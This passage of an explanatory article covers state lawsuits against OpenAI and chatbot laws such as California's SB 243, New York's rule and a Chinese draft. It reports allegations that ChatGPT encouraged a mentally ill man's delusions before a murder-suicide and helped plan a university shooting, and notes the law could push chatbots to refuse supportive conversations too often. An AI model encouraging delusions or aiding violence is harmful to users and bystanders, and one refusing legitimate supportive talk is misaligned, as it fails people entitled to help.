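State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and its attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation of the company, according to Rinkerman (2026). On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, these states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

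The states' approach may avoid much of the argument over free speech because it targets OpenAI's own advertising and announcements, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. It also gives developers a reason to describe their safeguards carefully. A company that promises to block harmful answers could face a deception claim if its classifier often misses them, and it could avoid that particular claim by promising nothing. The states would still need to show that the promises misled people.

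Another case, in federal court, concerns a man with mental illness who killed another person and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. A judge allowed this suit to run alongside a related one in state court, but did not rule on who was responsible (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). In another federal case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a man plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

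### Does any law require a check of each answer?

Court cases decide who pays after someone has been hurt, while California's SB 243 sets rules in advance. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions. The law excludes customer service bots and some video game characters.

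A company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website. It must also tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.

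The law adds protections for users the company knows are minors. By default, the company must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

SB 243 doesn't require a person or program to check each answer. A company could try to comply by training its model, checking its output, or both. Taken literally, a duty to prevent "suicide content" could also lead chatbots to refuse too often, because the law doesn't distinguish details of a method from a supportive conversation.

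People who suffer an injury because a company broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 for each violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and on how many crisis referrals they issued. A rise in referrals could mean that the software was detecting danger better, that more users were in danger, or that false alarms had increased.

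New York has had a similar law since November 2025, which requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. It doesn't require a second reader either, and no other American law appears to. China's internet regulator went further in a December 2025 draft, which proposed that a person take over the conversation when a user explicitly talks of suicide. Until then, the chatbot's answers would still reach the user without anyone reading them first.
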